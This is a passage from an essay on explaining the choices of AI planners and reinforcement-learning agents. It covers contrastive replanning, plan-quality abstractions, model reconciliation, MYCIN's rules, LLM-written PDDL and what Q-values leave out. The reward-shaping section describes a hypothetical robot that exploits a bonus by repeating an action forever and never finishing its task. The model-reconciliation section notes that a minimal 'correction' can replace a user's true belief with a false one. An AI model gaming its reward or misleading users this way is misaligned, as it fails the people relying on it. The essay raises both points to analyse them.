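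In a sense the planning model still caused the greedy planner's choice, because the order of the actions is part of the model's file, but it didn't do so through the facts in the proof. Davidson's later essay *Freedom to Act* describes a similar difficulty. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and knows that loosening his grip would do it, and the thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His want and his belief caused the movement, but he didn't let go for that reason. Davidson doubted that anyone could say in general how a want and a belief must cause an action for someone to act for that reason. With a planner, we can at least change one precondition at a time and see which changes alter its choice. This is harder with a neural network, which has no explicit preconditions to edit.

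The goal is a more secure part of the explanation than any single precondition. Both planners return a plan only if it ends with the robot in room B, so the goal helps explain why they returned this plan rather than one that doesn't get the robot there. But the goal alone isn't enough to explain why the plan includes a particular step.

Another way to get closer to the cause is to keep a log of the decision. Davies and Esfandiari do this in *Ex-Plan* for agents programmed with beliefs, desires and intentions. These agents choose from a library of stored plans, each with conditions that must hold before the agent can use it. In one example, a household robot orders beer online, and the user asks why it didn't get one from the fridge. The program looks up the plan that led to the order and finds another that would have fetched a beer, but only if the robot believed there was beer in the fridge.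 The log shows that the robot had dropped that belief, so the program gives this as the reason.

The agent checks such conditions when it selects a plan, so the answer refers to something the agent used in making the choice. The comparison is less certain. If the agent could have used several other stored plans to fetch the beer, the program assumes that the user means the one whose conditions are most similar to those of the plan the agent used. It doesn't check whether the alternative was relevant at the time.

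### Why the key and not the porter?

A log of a forward search would contain mainly states and scores, and Fox and colleagues say that showing someone two heuristic values is not a valid explanation unless the values are translated into something more informative. Both actions have proofs, so to explain why the robot didn't call the porter, we have to compare the two plans. The plan with the key has the lower fee, and the plan with the porter has fewer steps. Fox and colleagues point out that the user may have a different measure in mind from the planner's. It may then be enough to explain that the planner was minimising fees, as long as its plan is better by that measure.

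The explanation may also use a measure that the planner never used. Fox and colleagues wrote in 2017 that several planners for problems involving time and numbers could minimise the total duration of a plan, but almost none could minimise other measures, such as total cost. They suggested computing the cost of both plans afterwards with a separate program. If the planner's plan has the lower cost, that is a good justification for using it, but it doesn't explain why the planner chose it, because the planner didn't use cost in its search.

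Chakraborti and colleagues define an explanation to include both kinds of answer, those about what the planner does and those about the merits of the plans. The person must be able to verify either that the planning algorithm would not have produced the alternative, or that the alternative is no better by some criterion such as cost or preference.

### Turning the question into a constraint

*Model-Based Contrastive Explanations for Explainable Planning* (Krarup, Cashmore and colleagues, 2019) describes a more general version of the replanning in Borgo and colleagues' XAI-Plan system. A program turns "why A rather than B?" into a constraint that requires B, adds the constraint to the planning model, and plans again. The method covers seven kinds of question, about whether an action is in the plan, whether another could replace it, and when actions happen and in what order.

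How the constraint works depends on the question. If the user asks why the robot never calls the porter, the program creates a new fact, has-called-porter, makes it an effect of call-porter, and adds it to the goal, so every plan that reaches the goal must include the call. If the user asks why the robot starts by taking the key instead of calling the porter, the program applies call-porter to the starting state and plans from the resulting state.

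The main example is a robot that has to visit five waypoints. It goes from waypoint 2 to waypoint 1 and straight back again, which looks like a waste of time. When the user asks why, the program forbids the return move and plans again. The original plan takes 19.80 units of time and the new one takes 20.81, so going straight back saves about one unit. The user could also ask why the robot doesn't go to waypoint 4 earlier. The answer is that the robot can't leave waypoint 4, so the planner finds no way to visit the remaining waypoints.

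Fox and colleagues had already noticed that if the user's action is inserted and the planner runs again, the new plan may undo the action and return to the original plan. If the user wants the robot to put the key down, for instance, it might put the key down and pick it up again. Forbidding the planner to return to the state where the user intervened doesn't fully solve this, because it can rejoin the old plan a few steps later. In that case, they suggest giving the user the cost of each route up to the point where the two plans meet.

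*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) turned the method into a dialogue in which the user can keep adding constraints. Any plan that satisfies the added constraints also solves the original problem. If such a plan is better than the original, the planner must have missed it the first time, so the original plan's quality can't explain why the planner chose it over the better one. The comparison can therefore reveal something about the search, although the paper states that the method can't directly address questions about the planning process. The method works with any suitable planner, so it has no access to how a particular one makes decisions.

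For the same paper, the researchers showed 15 people videos of plans from three domains and collected 168 questions. Of these, 157 began with "why", and the researchers classed 151 as contrastive. The most common type, with 75 questions, was "why is action A used in the plan, rather than not being used?". A causal chain from the action to the goal could satisfy someone who asked that, so the figures don't show that all 151 questions called for an alternative plan. But in another 35 questions, people asked why the plan used one action in a given state instead of another, and a causal chain can't answer that.

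The planner can also change anything the constraint doesn't fix, as it did in the example with two trucks and two packages. Even if the plans differ only where the constraint requires it, the user may see that the alternative has a higher cost without seeing why.

### Finding the cause of the difference

*Explaining Plan Quality Differences* (Krarup, Coles and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to find out why one plan costs more than another. The program removes a detail, such as a precondition or the time an action takes, from both the original planning problem and the version with the user's constraint, then plans again for each. If the two new plans cost the same, the program reports the missing detail as a cause of the difference. The paper calls such a change an abstraction. It can only make a problem less restrictive, so every plan that worked before still works.

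For example, suppose a planner uses Truck 1 for a delivery and the user asks why it didn't use Truck 2. The plan with Truck 2 takes longer because it follows a longer route, but this doesn't explain why Truck 2 needs that route. The cause is a weight limit on a bridge along the short route. If we remove the limit, Truck 2 can take the short route too, and the difference between the plans disappears.

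Two formulas measure how well an abstraction works. Let Π be the original problem, Πᶜ the problem with the user's constraint, and α the abstraction. The plans for the two problems are π and πᶜ, and after the abstraction they are π_α and πᶜ_α. M gives the cost of a plan, and D gives the size of the difference in cost between two plans. The degree of convergence is the share of the original difference that the abstraction removes:

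Conv(Π, Πᶜ, α) = 1 − D(π_α, πᶜ_α) / D(π, πᶜ)

The degree of perturbation is how much the abstraction changes the cost of the original plan, as a share of that cost:

Pert(Π, α) = D(π, π_α) / M(π)

A good explanation has a convergence of 1 and a perturbation of 0. Suppose the short route over the bridge takes 20 minutes and the long road takes 30:

| Abstraction | Best plan | Best plan with Truck 2 | Convergence | Perturbation |
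|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 20 | 30 | – | – |
| no weight limit on the bridge | 20 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| driving takes no time | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| no speed limit on the long road | 20 | 24 | 0.6 | 0 |
| trucks can carry more parcels | 20 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

If driving took no time, the trucks would be equally fast, but the user learns very little about this delivery from that. The perturbation of 1 reflects this. The speed limit explains part of the difference, and the trucks' capacity explains none of it. If the constraint makes the problem unsolvable, there is no second plan to measure, so the method assigns a very large difference. The perturbation formula also requires the original plan to have a nonzero cost, so it would not work for the robot's zero-cost plan with the key.

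Many abstractions may remove the difference. In their 2024 experiments, Krarup and colleagues used a delivery problem with a refrigerated truck and an ordinary one. The refrigerated truck needs 25 minutes, but the ordinary truck has to take a 35-minute route that delivers the meat first, because the meat would spoil on the shorter route. The program tried 585 sets of abstractions, and 489 of them made the two costs equal or nearly equal. Eight were optimal, meaning they needed the fewest changes and affected the original plan's cost least.

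One of those eight was that meat never spoils, which most people would accept as a reason. Another, which the program found first, removed the fact that records whether food is in a truck. The ordinary truck could then make the delivery while the refrigerated truck stayed parked at the depot and still kept the meat cold. By their measures, this is as good as saying that meat never spoils, but few people would accept it as the reason for using the refrigerated truck.

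The search can also be slow, because each abstraction requires more planning. One planetary rover problem took nearly three hours. In *Finding Human-Aligned Abstractions Efficiently for Explaining Plan Quality Differences* (2026), Krarup, Coles and colleagues reduced the work by not adding further changes to a set that already removes the difference, and by using heuristics to choose what to try next. Their fastest version took 218 seconds on average to find the first abstraction that worked, compared with 323 seconds for a search without a heuristic. They tested it with randomly chosen constraints, not questions from users.

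### How people explain the difference

The heuristics in that work came from a study that Krarup and colleagues presented at ICAPS in 2026. They wanted to know whether people explain differences between plans by pointing to the kinds of detail that an abstraction removes. They recruited 20 people online and gave each four problems, about delivering food, photographing objects from a satellite, building houses and collecting samples with a rover.

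For each problem, participants read a plain-language description and saw the best plan. They then imagined an added constraint, such as having to use a different truck. They saw the worse plan that resulted, or learned that no plan existed, and explained why. Participants answered two such questions per problem, which gave 160 explanations. Two people independently matched each explanation to abstractions of the problem, and the researchers calculated the convergence and perturbation of each.

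| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| Explanations correspond to abstractions | 151 of 160 explanations |
| The abstractions remove the whole difference | 159 of 265 abstractions |
| Those that do so leave the original plan's cost unchanged | 127 of 159 |
| Each explanation uses one abstraction | 71 of 151 explanations |
| The content comes from the problem, the question, the plans, and reasoning about them | 88.3% of the text |
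| People give causes and don't just describe the difference | 123 of 160 explanations |

The results supported most of the hypotheses, but not the one about single abstractions. More than half of the explanations that used any abstraction used at least two. The companion paper still says people tend to use fewer abstractions, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

Some of the explanations were mistaken. In one satellite question, many participants blamed the time needed to switch on and calibrate a second instrument. The satellite could do this while doing other things, so removing that time did not change the cost. People readily give causal explanations, but 48 of the 265 abstractions had no effect on the cost difference.

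In another case, the formula may be wrong. Participants had to explain why the delivery became impossible with a large, unrefrigerated truck. The most common reason, given in 16 explanations, was that the truck was too heavy for the bridge. The researchers counted this as only a partial cause. Without the weight limit, the large truck could reach the butcher before the meat spoiled, but the whole trip would still take longer than the original plan. But participants were asked why there was no plan, and the weight limit seems to answer that completely.

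The study was small, and the researchers say they did not intend it to confirm the hypotheses. They tested most results against a 50% baseline because they had no earlier evidence to suggest a better one. They also seem to have treated the 160 explanations as independent, although each person wrote eight of them. The participants wrote explanations but did not judge any, so the study can't show whether a program's explanations of this kind would help people.

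### Did the difference matter to the planner?

An abstraction identifies what makes one plan better than another. That difference explains the planner's choice only if the planner chose the plan because it was better. On difficult problems, researchers can't always be sure that a planner has found the best plan. For the experiments with the faster search, Krarup and colleagues gave the planner 30 minutes per problem and treated the result as a reasonable substitute for the optimum.

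In the robot's case, removing the porter's fee makes both plans free, so by this method the fee is the cause of the difference in cost. If we run the exhaustive planner again without the fee, it calls the porter, because the two plans now cost the same and calling the porter takes fewer steps. The fee was therefore why it had preferred the key. The greedy planner still takes the key without the fee, so the fee did not affect its choice, even though it made the key plan cheaper than the alternative.

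## What if the planner's model or its vocabulary is wrong?

The exhaustive planner took the key because, in its planning model, unlock needs has-key. If the lock has rusted, the robot takes the key, puts it in the lock and can't turn it. The proof for take-key still contains no mistake. Every causal link matches the planning model, and the action passes all three tests of necessity because those tests use the same model.

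A proof is sound relative to its axioms, meaning its conclusion is true if the axioms are. Here the axioms come from the planning model, and one of them, that having the key is enough to open this door, is false. The proof therefore shows only that taking the key would help if the world worked as the model describes.

We can repair the model by adding a new fact, lock-turns, as a precondition of unlock, and leaving it out of the starting state. The planner then returns a plan to call the porter. But someone has to think of rust in advance, and also of a bent key or a bolt on the other side. John McCarthy called this the qualification problem. His example in *Circumscription* (1980) was crossing a river in a rowing boat. The oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken and the right fit for each other. Anyone can think of another requirement, however long the list gets.

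McCarthy proposed that a program should assume the only obstacles are those that follow from what it knows. It can then act without listing every possible obstacle, but it has to withdraw its conclusion if it learns about the rust. On this view, each step in the robot's proof depends on an unstated assumption that nothing unusual gets in the way.

If the planner's model is false, the proof doesn't justify the action, but it may still explain what caused it. The planner took the key because its model had the key opening the door, just as people act on mistaken beliefs. An engineer who finds the robot stuck at the door can use the proof to locate the entry in the model that needs correcting.

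### Rules without their reasons

A model can also be correct but omit the reasons its entries are correct. The best-known case is MYCIN, an expert system from the 1970s that advised doctors on infections. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, includes a transcript in which MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. The user types WHY, and MYCIN displays the rule it is trying to apply. It has already established three properties of the organism, and under the rule, if the infection also began outside hospital, there is strong evidence that the organism belongs to a certain family of bacteria. Typing WHY again brings up the larger goal, which is to identify the organism. Typing HOW brings up the evidence for a fact, which in one case is just "You said so" and a question number.

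MYCIN recorded its goals and rules as it ran, so these displays were faithful. But they were poor material for teaching, as William Clancey found when he tried to use the rules with medical students. One rule was "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." Clancey had written an essay in 1975 about why this rule was hard to understand. He knew what the words meant but not why the rule was right.

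MYCIN had a rule against giving tetracycline to young children because the drug binds to growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982) points out that MYCIN contained nothing about bones or teeth. This matters in unusual cases, when an expert who knows the reason for a rule can decide to break it. A doctor who knows that the harm is discoloured teeth might still give the drug to a child with a deadly infection, but someone who has only the rule can't weigh the two harms.

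Clancey also found that some of MYCIN's strategy was hidden in the order of the conditions in its rules. The rule that connects alcoholism with certain bacteria has five conditions:

1. The infection is meningitis.
2. There is only circumstantial evidence.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is over 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

MYCIN checked the conditions in this order, so it established that the patient had meningitis before it asked which kind. That is a sensible way to diagnose an illness, but the program had no record that anyone had intended it. The rule's author included the age condition to screen out children before the question about alcohol, on the assumption that children aren't alcoholics. A reader who took all five conditions as medical reasons would wrongly conclude that being over 17 affects which bacteria are likely.

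MYCIN tried its rules in numerical order, which was arbitrary, so the true answer to "why did you ask about alcohol before steroids?" could be that rule 535 comes before rule 543. The greedy planner had the same problem when it took the key because of the order of a list.

William Swartout tried to store the missing reasons in *XPLAIN* (1983), which he applied to a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug. He thought the reasons are lost when a programmer writes the code, because the code can run without them. XPLAIN therefore wrote the advice program automatically from medical facts and general principles, and kept a record of how it had done so. One fact was that too much calcium in the blood can disturb the heart's rhythm in the same way as digitalis. One principle was to check for anything that makes a drug more dangerous and to lower the dose if it is present.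 Using its record, XPLAIN could explain a lower dose by citing the danger to the heart.

This only moves the gap down a level, because XPLAIN's facts could be false, like any planner's, and had no stored reasons of their own. Clancey had already noticed that such explanations have no natural end. Explaining the tetracycline rule soon leads to the chemistry of bonding, but in practice people stop at something they already accept, such as that people don't want black teeth.

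Clancey first thought of such reasons as an objective record of why a rule is correct, but in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993) he called them design rationales. They help people improve a model, and people can find any number of them for or against the same rule as circumstances change. Evidence from his earlier work fits this view. When he asked doctors to justify rules they followed, they often couldn't, or they answered so slowly and tentatively that they clearly weren't reporting steps they had gone through. Such a reason may be a good justification, but someone produced it after the rule was in use. XPLAIN is a partial exception, because it derived its advice program from the stored reasons.

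### The proof without its names

So far, we have assumed that the words in the model accurately describe what they stand for. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), Drew McDermott warned researchers against naming parts of their programs after what they hoped those parts would do. A programmer who calls the main loop UNDERSTAND may persuade readers, and himself, that the program understands something. McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone was still convinced that the program understood anything.

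We can do the same to the proof for take-key:

```
p3
└─ a3        gives p3, needs p2
   └─ a2     gives p2, needs p1
      └─ a1  gives p1, needs nothing
```

The proof is still valid. Removing a1 still breaks the plan, and a planner given the renamed model returns the same three steps. But a reader can no longer tell what a1 is for in ordinary terms. Without the names, the proof doesn't show whether the robot is fetching a key or looking up a code, and neither does the Q-value of 0.81. The proof still shows that there are three steps and how each depends on the one before, which the Q-value leaves out.

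Planning researchers ignore names when they decide whether two problems are the same. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) defines two problems as equivalent if we can turn one into the other by swapping its facts one for one. Names can affect language models, but meaningful names don't always help. Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, asked language models to write planning programs and found that they sometimes planned better when symbols replaced the meaningful names, so that "(at dog kitchen)" became "(p2 o1 o3)".

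A readable proof therefore combines a structure that the program checked with names that a person chose. If someone renames has-key to is-authorised, the planner returns the same plan, but a reader will think the robot obtained permission before it opened the door. The planner can't detect this mistake, so something outside it has to keep the name accurate, such as a sensor that makes has-key true only when the robot is holding the key. The same applies when researchers fit named symbols to an agent that is already trained. Researchers have tested how much people rely on the names by replacing them with anonymous symbols.

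### When the user has a different model

A plan can also puzzle someone because their model differs from the planner's. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) argued that a planner delivers a "soliloquy" when it explains a plan only in terms of its own model. They proposed that the planner should correct the user's model just enough for the plan to make sense.

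Let M_R be the robot's model and M_H the user's. C(π, M) is the cost of plan π in model M, and it is infinite if the plan doesn't work there. C*(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan in M. The robot has chosen a plan π* that is the cheapest in its own model, but the user can see a cheaper one:

C(π*, M_R) = C*(M_R), but C(π*, M_H) > C*(M_H)

An explanation is a set of changes that bring parts of M_H into line with M_R. If M′ is the user's model after the changes, the explanation is complete when

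C(π*, M′) = C*(M′)

The smallest complete set of corrections is called the minimally complete explanation. A program can find it by starting from the user's model and searching through possible corrections until the robot's plan is the best one.

In their worked case, a robot has to carry a block to another place. It picks up the block, tucks in its arm, moves and puts the block down. The user doesn't see why it tucks in its arm. The two models differ in three ways:

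| | Robot's model | User's model |
|---|---|---|
| Moving needs a tucked arm | yes | no |
| Moving needs a lowered body | yes | no |
| Tucking the arm also lowers the body | yes | no |

The minimally complete explanation is that the robot can move only with its arm tucked. Once the user knows this, their shortest plan has the same four steps as the robot's. The other two differences don't matter yet.

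They could matter later if the user learns that moving also needs a lowered body. The robot's plan will then seem to fail, because the user still doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers the body. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no later correction can undo it. Here, a monotonic explanation needs two corrections, for example that moving needs a tucked arm and that tucking the arm lowers the body.

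We can apply the same idea to the robot and the locked door. Different users need different explanations of the plan take-key, unlock, enter, although its proof is always the same:

| The user's mistake | The plan the user expects | Smallest correction |
|---|---|---|
| The door is already open | enter | The door starts locked |
| Unlocking needs no key | unlock, enter | Unlocking needs a key |
| The porter is free | call-porter, enter | The porter charges 0.2 |

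The definition treats the robot's model as the standard, whether or not it is true. Suppose the user knows that the lock has rusted and expects the robot to call the porter. The smallest "correction" is to delete the user's belief that the lock must be able to turn. This deletion makes the robot's plan optimal in the user's model, so it counts as a complete explanation even though it replaces a true belief with a false one. Chakraborti and colleagues mention that the user could instead negotiate a change to the robot's model, but their method doesn't cover that.

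The method also requires knowledge of the user's model, and it assumes that the user can find the best plan as well as the planner can. Even when both conditions hold, there may be several smallest explanations. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* reports that users value some of them more than others, although they are equivalent in theory.

*Using State Abstractions to Compute Personalized Contrastive Explanations for AI Agent Behavior* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2021) relaxes the requirement to know the user's model. It assumes that the user has a less detailed version of the robot's model, and it uses the user's question to estimate which details are missing. In the paper's example, a Mars rover returns to its base before it collects a rock sample. Someone who asks why it didn't go straight to the rock probably doesn't know about the battery,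 so the rover explains that sampling needs a charge above 75%. If an engineer asks why it didn't charge from its solar panels on the way, the rover explains that the panels aren't active.

### Testing the corrections on people

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues tested model reconciliation in a follow-up study, also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. In its search-and-rescue scenario, a robot inside a damaged building had an up-to-date map, and a commander outside had an old one. The maps differed only in which paths were blocked by rubble.

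In the first experiment, 22 people played the robot. Each marked changes on a teammate's faulty map to convince the teammate that 12 plans were correct and as short as possible. The researchers asked ten of them to use as little information as they could, and most of this group's explanations were minimally complete. The other 12 had no such instruction and mostly marked every difference between the maps, which contradicted the researchers' prediction that people would leave out irrelevant details on their own. More people agreed that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and some added written comparisons of different routes. Because the researchers told everyone to correct the map, the experiment can't show that people would choose this kind of explanation unprompted.

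In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander. They saw 12 plans and judged whether each was the best possible or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. The paper reports that people who asked for an explanation were "overwhelmingly" able to choose correctly, but it gives the percentages only in a chart. The experiment had no comparison group that received a causal chain instead, so it doesn't show that corrections work better than a proof.

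People's requests for explanations only partly matched the theory. They asked for one in roughly a third of the cases where the plan was already the best on their own map, and didn't ask in roughly 40% of the cases where it wasn't. An earlier 2018 version of the report bases these rates on 447 cases, but 27 people with 12 maps each would give only 324, so the rates are best treated as rough.

The 2018 version also shows that the robot would need higher-cost plans to avoid explanations. The robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections. Plans that already looked best on the commander's map needed no corrections but had a cost of 16. A compromise needed one correction and had a cost of 8.5.

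Most participants also agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. In this scenario the robot had the accurate map, so that trust was reasonable. The study doesn't show whether people would notice if the robot confidently corrected them using a wrong map.

### Planning models written by language models

Writing planning models takes expertise, so researchers have started using language models to write them, usually in PDDL, the standard language for planning problems. A domain file describes the actions, and a problem file describes the objects, the starting state and the goal. If either file is wrong, the planner may still find a plan and a valid proof, but for a different task from the one the user described.

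Zuo and colleagues measured how often this happens with problem files. They gave language models a description in English and a correct domain file. For GPT-4o, the results were:

| Problem files written by GPT-4o | Share |
|---|---|
| Follow the rules of PDDL | 96.1% |
| Have a plan that a planner can find | 94.4% |
| Match the task described | 24.8% |

Roughly three quarters of the files for which a planner could find a plan therefore described the wrong task. GPT-4o is an old model by now, but the gap hasn't disappeared. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) let a language model revise its file up to twice. They accepted a file only if a planner solved it, a separate program confirmed the plan, and a second call to a language model found no mismatch with the description. Accepted files could still differ substantially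 from the reference files. This also happened with the newer models gpt-5.5 and opus-4.7, especially in problems involving time or numbers. Some of these differences may be harmless, because for many domains they could compare only the form of the files and not their meaning.

Errors in the actions matter even more for explanations, because proofs use preconditions and effects. *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (2025) examined 27 errors that remained after the language model o3-mini had tried to fix the files it wrote. About a third were wrong preconditions or effects, such as omitting that an agent must be holding an object before it can put it down. In another case, o3-mini added a wine bottle to a cabinet although none had been observed there. The planner found a plan, but it failed in the simulator.

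Language models have not been reliable at finding such errors either. In a preliminary experiment in *Text2World* (2025), a language model judged whether domain files contained errors of meaning and was right 55.0% of the time, close to guessing. Its instructions included an example of such an error, unlocking a door without a key. *LLMs as Planning Formalizers* (2025), a survey, finds that language models are promising for repairing syntax but that errors of meaning remain a significant challenge.

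A stronger check is to compare the generated model with a trusted one. *SPAR* (2025), which concerns drones, tests each model's plans in the other. Suppose a language model omits the requirement that unlock needs has-key. The planner then returns the plan unlock, enter, which fails in the trusted model and exposes the error. Testing only the trusted model's plan would miss it, because take-key, unlock, enter also works in the faulty model. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) uses known plans and landmarks as feedback for improving a generated model. Neither would reveal the missing requirement in this problem, since the known plan still works and has-key isn't a landmark when the robot can call the porter, but a second problem without the porter would reveal it.

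Other researchers judge the model only by whether its plans work. *PDDLCoder* (2026) does this for 23 domains and doesn't claim that the generated files are equivalent to the originals, because the same description can have several correct encodings. This is a reasonable test of plans but a weak test of explanations. Suppose a language model attaches has-key to the wrong action, so that enter needs the key and unlock doesn't. The planner may still return take-key, unlock, enter. That plan works in the real building and passes the test in both directions, but according to its proof the robot took the key to walk through an open door. To expose the mistake, we need a plan that works in only one of the two models, such as call-porter followed by enter, which works in the building but not in the generated model.

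## What does a Q-value leave out?

The learned robot has no planning model for an engineer to correct, only Q-values such as the 0.81 for taking the key. People who call these values opaque may mean that a single number doesn't show which future it summarises, since many courses of events can add up to 0.81, or that they can't see how a neural network computed it. Either problem can occur without the other. We worked out the robot's Q-values by hand, so we know exactly how they were computed, but nothing in 0.81 indicates a key or a door. A network could also print a readable list of the states it predicts, and we still wouldn't know how it had arrived at them.

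### One number for many futures

In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) wanted to explain an action by its intended outcome, meaning the future states that went into its Q-value but are lost in the final number. They deliberately set aside the network's internal computations. They cite the psychologist Bertram Malle, who estimated that about 70% of everyday explanations of behaviour refer to intentions.

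Their first theorem states that if a problem has several optimal policies, nobody can work out the intended outcome from the Q-values after training. The proof uses a problem with two moves. From the start, the agent goes up or down and earns nothing. It then goes up or down again and earns 2 if it repeats its first move and 1 if it doesn't. Later rewards count in full, so the Q-values are:

| State | Up | Down |
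|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 |
| After going up | 2 | 1 |
| After going down | 1 | 2 |

The start is worth 2 whether the agent is heading for up-up or down-down, so we can't tell from the value which it will do. Yau and colleagues point out that we therefore can't predict what an agent will do from the behaviour of earlier agents with similar Q-values.

The example doesn't support their broad conclusion that no post-hoc method could produce such explanations. The tie leaves only the first move open, and someone who asks why the agent went up already knows that move. If they also have the whole table and know where each move leads, they can see that the agent will go up again, because 2 is more than 1. They can work out what would have followed from going down in the same way.

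Ties can also come later. In a test with a simulated taxi, Yau and colleagues found a state where the best and second-best actions led to different but equally good routes. When the taxi's actions tie, the table doesn't determine which route it will take. But if the agent breaks ties at random, no single intended route exists to recover, and the right answer is that the taxi will take one of the two.

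The robot's problem has only one optimal policy, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. We can roll the policy forward. After take-key, unlock has the highest Q-value, and after unlock, enter does. This gives us the sequence of actions and states, and we can use the planning model to build the proof tree from it.

This works only if we know what the actions do. Suppose we have the rewards and all the Q-values, but no description of the actions. We can still work out the value of the next state from the Bellman equation. Taking the key is worth 0.81 and earns no immediate reward, so the next state must be worth 0.81 ÷ 0.9 = 0.9. Only the state where the robot holds the key and the door is locked has that value. Unlocking is worth 0.9, so it must lead to a state worth 1. But two states are worth 1: the door is open in both, and the robot holds the key in one and nothing in the other. We can't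 tell from the rewards and Q-values which one unlocking leads to, so we don't know whether it uses up the key. Without a model of the actions, then, we can lose information even when no two actions tie for best.

### What rolling the policy forward still misses

When we roll a policy forward, we use the world as it is now. The agent learned its Q-values in training, when the world may have been different.

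Yau and colleagues show this with blackjack, in which a player takes cards to get as close to 21 as possible and loses by going over. The player's cards total 7 and the dealer shows a 5. They compared a well-trained agent with one that had learned from a small, fixed set of recorded experience. The second agent stops taking cards too early. A simulation can reveal the early stopping, but it deals cards at the true odds, so it can't show the odds that the agent learned. During training, Yau and colleagues had also recorded which future states contributed to each Q-value. The record showed that the agent stopped early because it overestimated its risk of going over 21.

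Yau and colleagues found a different mismatch in cartpole, a task in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The record from training contained a much wider spread of futures than the simulation. The cart follows fixed rules, so a simulation from the same position always produces the same path. But the agent received only coarse readings, with 162 possible combinations of position, speed and angle. Each reading covers many real positions, and small differences between them can lead to very different paths, which they believe explains the wider spread.

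Other causes they list are a biased learning method and conditions that change after training. Such changes are especially common when other agents are involved, because those agents can change their behaviour.

The robot could have the same problem. Suppose that during its training the porter came only half the times it called, but now he always comes. When he didn't come, the robot paid the fee and was back at the start, which is worth 0.81. The learned value of call-porter is then

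−0.2 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.81) = 0.61

If we simulate the call today, the porter opens the door, the robot enters, and the total is 0.70. The Q-value is 0.61, and the gap of 0.09 is useful because it shows that the Q-value reflects something worse than what would happen now. But we can't tell what that is from the gap, because a porter who always came and charged 0.29 would also have produced a value of 0.61.

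### What the size of a Q-value means

Designers can change every Q-value in a state without changing what the agent should do. A Q-value of 0.81 for take-key is therefore not necessarily high, though a user might read it that way, perhaps because it looks like 81%.

They often have a practical reason to do so. The robot earns nothing until it enters room B, so it may wander for a long time before it learns anything. To speed up learning, designers add small rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential. When the agent moves from s to the next state s′, it receives the extra reward

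F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole run, these extra rewards nearly all cancel. The first step adds γΦ(s′), and the next step takes away Φ(s′), which the discount turns into γΦ(s′). If the potential is 0 where the task ends, only −Φ(s) from the starting state is left. Every action in that state therefore changes in value by the same amount:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

To raise the robot's Q-values by 5, we can set the potential to −5 in every state where the robot is outside room B and to 0 inside. Each step that leaves the robot outside now earns an extra 0.9 × (−5) + 5 = 0.5, and entering earns an extra 5. With the door open, entering is worth 1 + 5 = 6. With the key in hand, unlocking is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.9, so taking the key is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 5.9 = 5.81. A potential of +5 outside lowers the values by the same amount:

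| Action at the start | Original | Raised by 5 | Lowered by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| take-key | 0.81 | 5.81 | −4.19 |
| wait | 0.729 | 5.729 | −4.271 |
| call-porter | 0.70 | 5.70 | −4.30 |

In the middle column, the robot receives 0.5 for waiting, but taking the key is still the best action. In the last column, every action looks bad, but the robot should still take the key. The ratios between the values also mean little. Waiting was originally worth 90% as much as taking the key, and after the increase it is worth almost 99%.

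The potential can also differ between states, so we can't use Q-values to judge whether the robot is making progress. If the starting state has a potential of −5 and every other state has a potential of 0, the highest Q-value falls from 5.81 to 0.9 when the robot picks up the key, and someone watching the number would think the robot had made a mistake.

Differences between the Q-values of actions in the same state are more reliable. Taking the key scores 0.11 higher than calling the porter in all three columns. But the size of this gap depends on the scale of the rewards. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* notes that multiplying all rewards by a positive constant also leaves the best policy unchanged, and multiplying them by ten would turn 0.11 into 1.1.

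Extra rewards that don't come from a potential are risky, and Ng and colleagues trace some well-known bugs in reward shaping to them. Suppose the designer gives the robot 0.2 every time it takes the key. The planning model lets the robot repeat take-key when it already holds the key, so it can collect 0.2 forever, which is worth 0.2 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 2. Taking the key once and then entering is worth only 1.01, so the robot never enters. If holding the key while the door is locked has a potential of 0.2 instead, the robot gains 0.18 the first time it takes the key and loses 0.02 each time it repeats the action.

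Their result covers changes that are safe whatever the agent's actions do. Other changes may also be safe in a particular task. For example, if the porter's fee rises to 0.5, calling him is worth 0.40, and the robot should still take the key. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the changes that preserve the best policies in a given task.

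Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares an agent that receives shaping rewards with one that doesn't but starts with Q-values set from the same potential. Both make identical updates throughout learning, and for a broad class of policies their behaviour is indistinguishable. Two robots could therefore learn and act identically while one values taking the key at 0.81 and the other at 5.81.

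### A value function as a list of conditions

Q-values are hard to interpret partly because of how we usually store them. If we know what an agent's actions do, we can write its value function in a form people can read.

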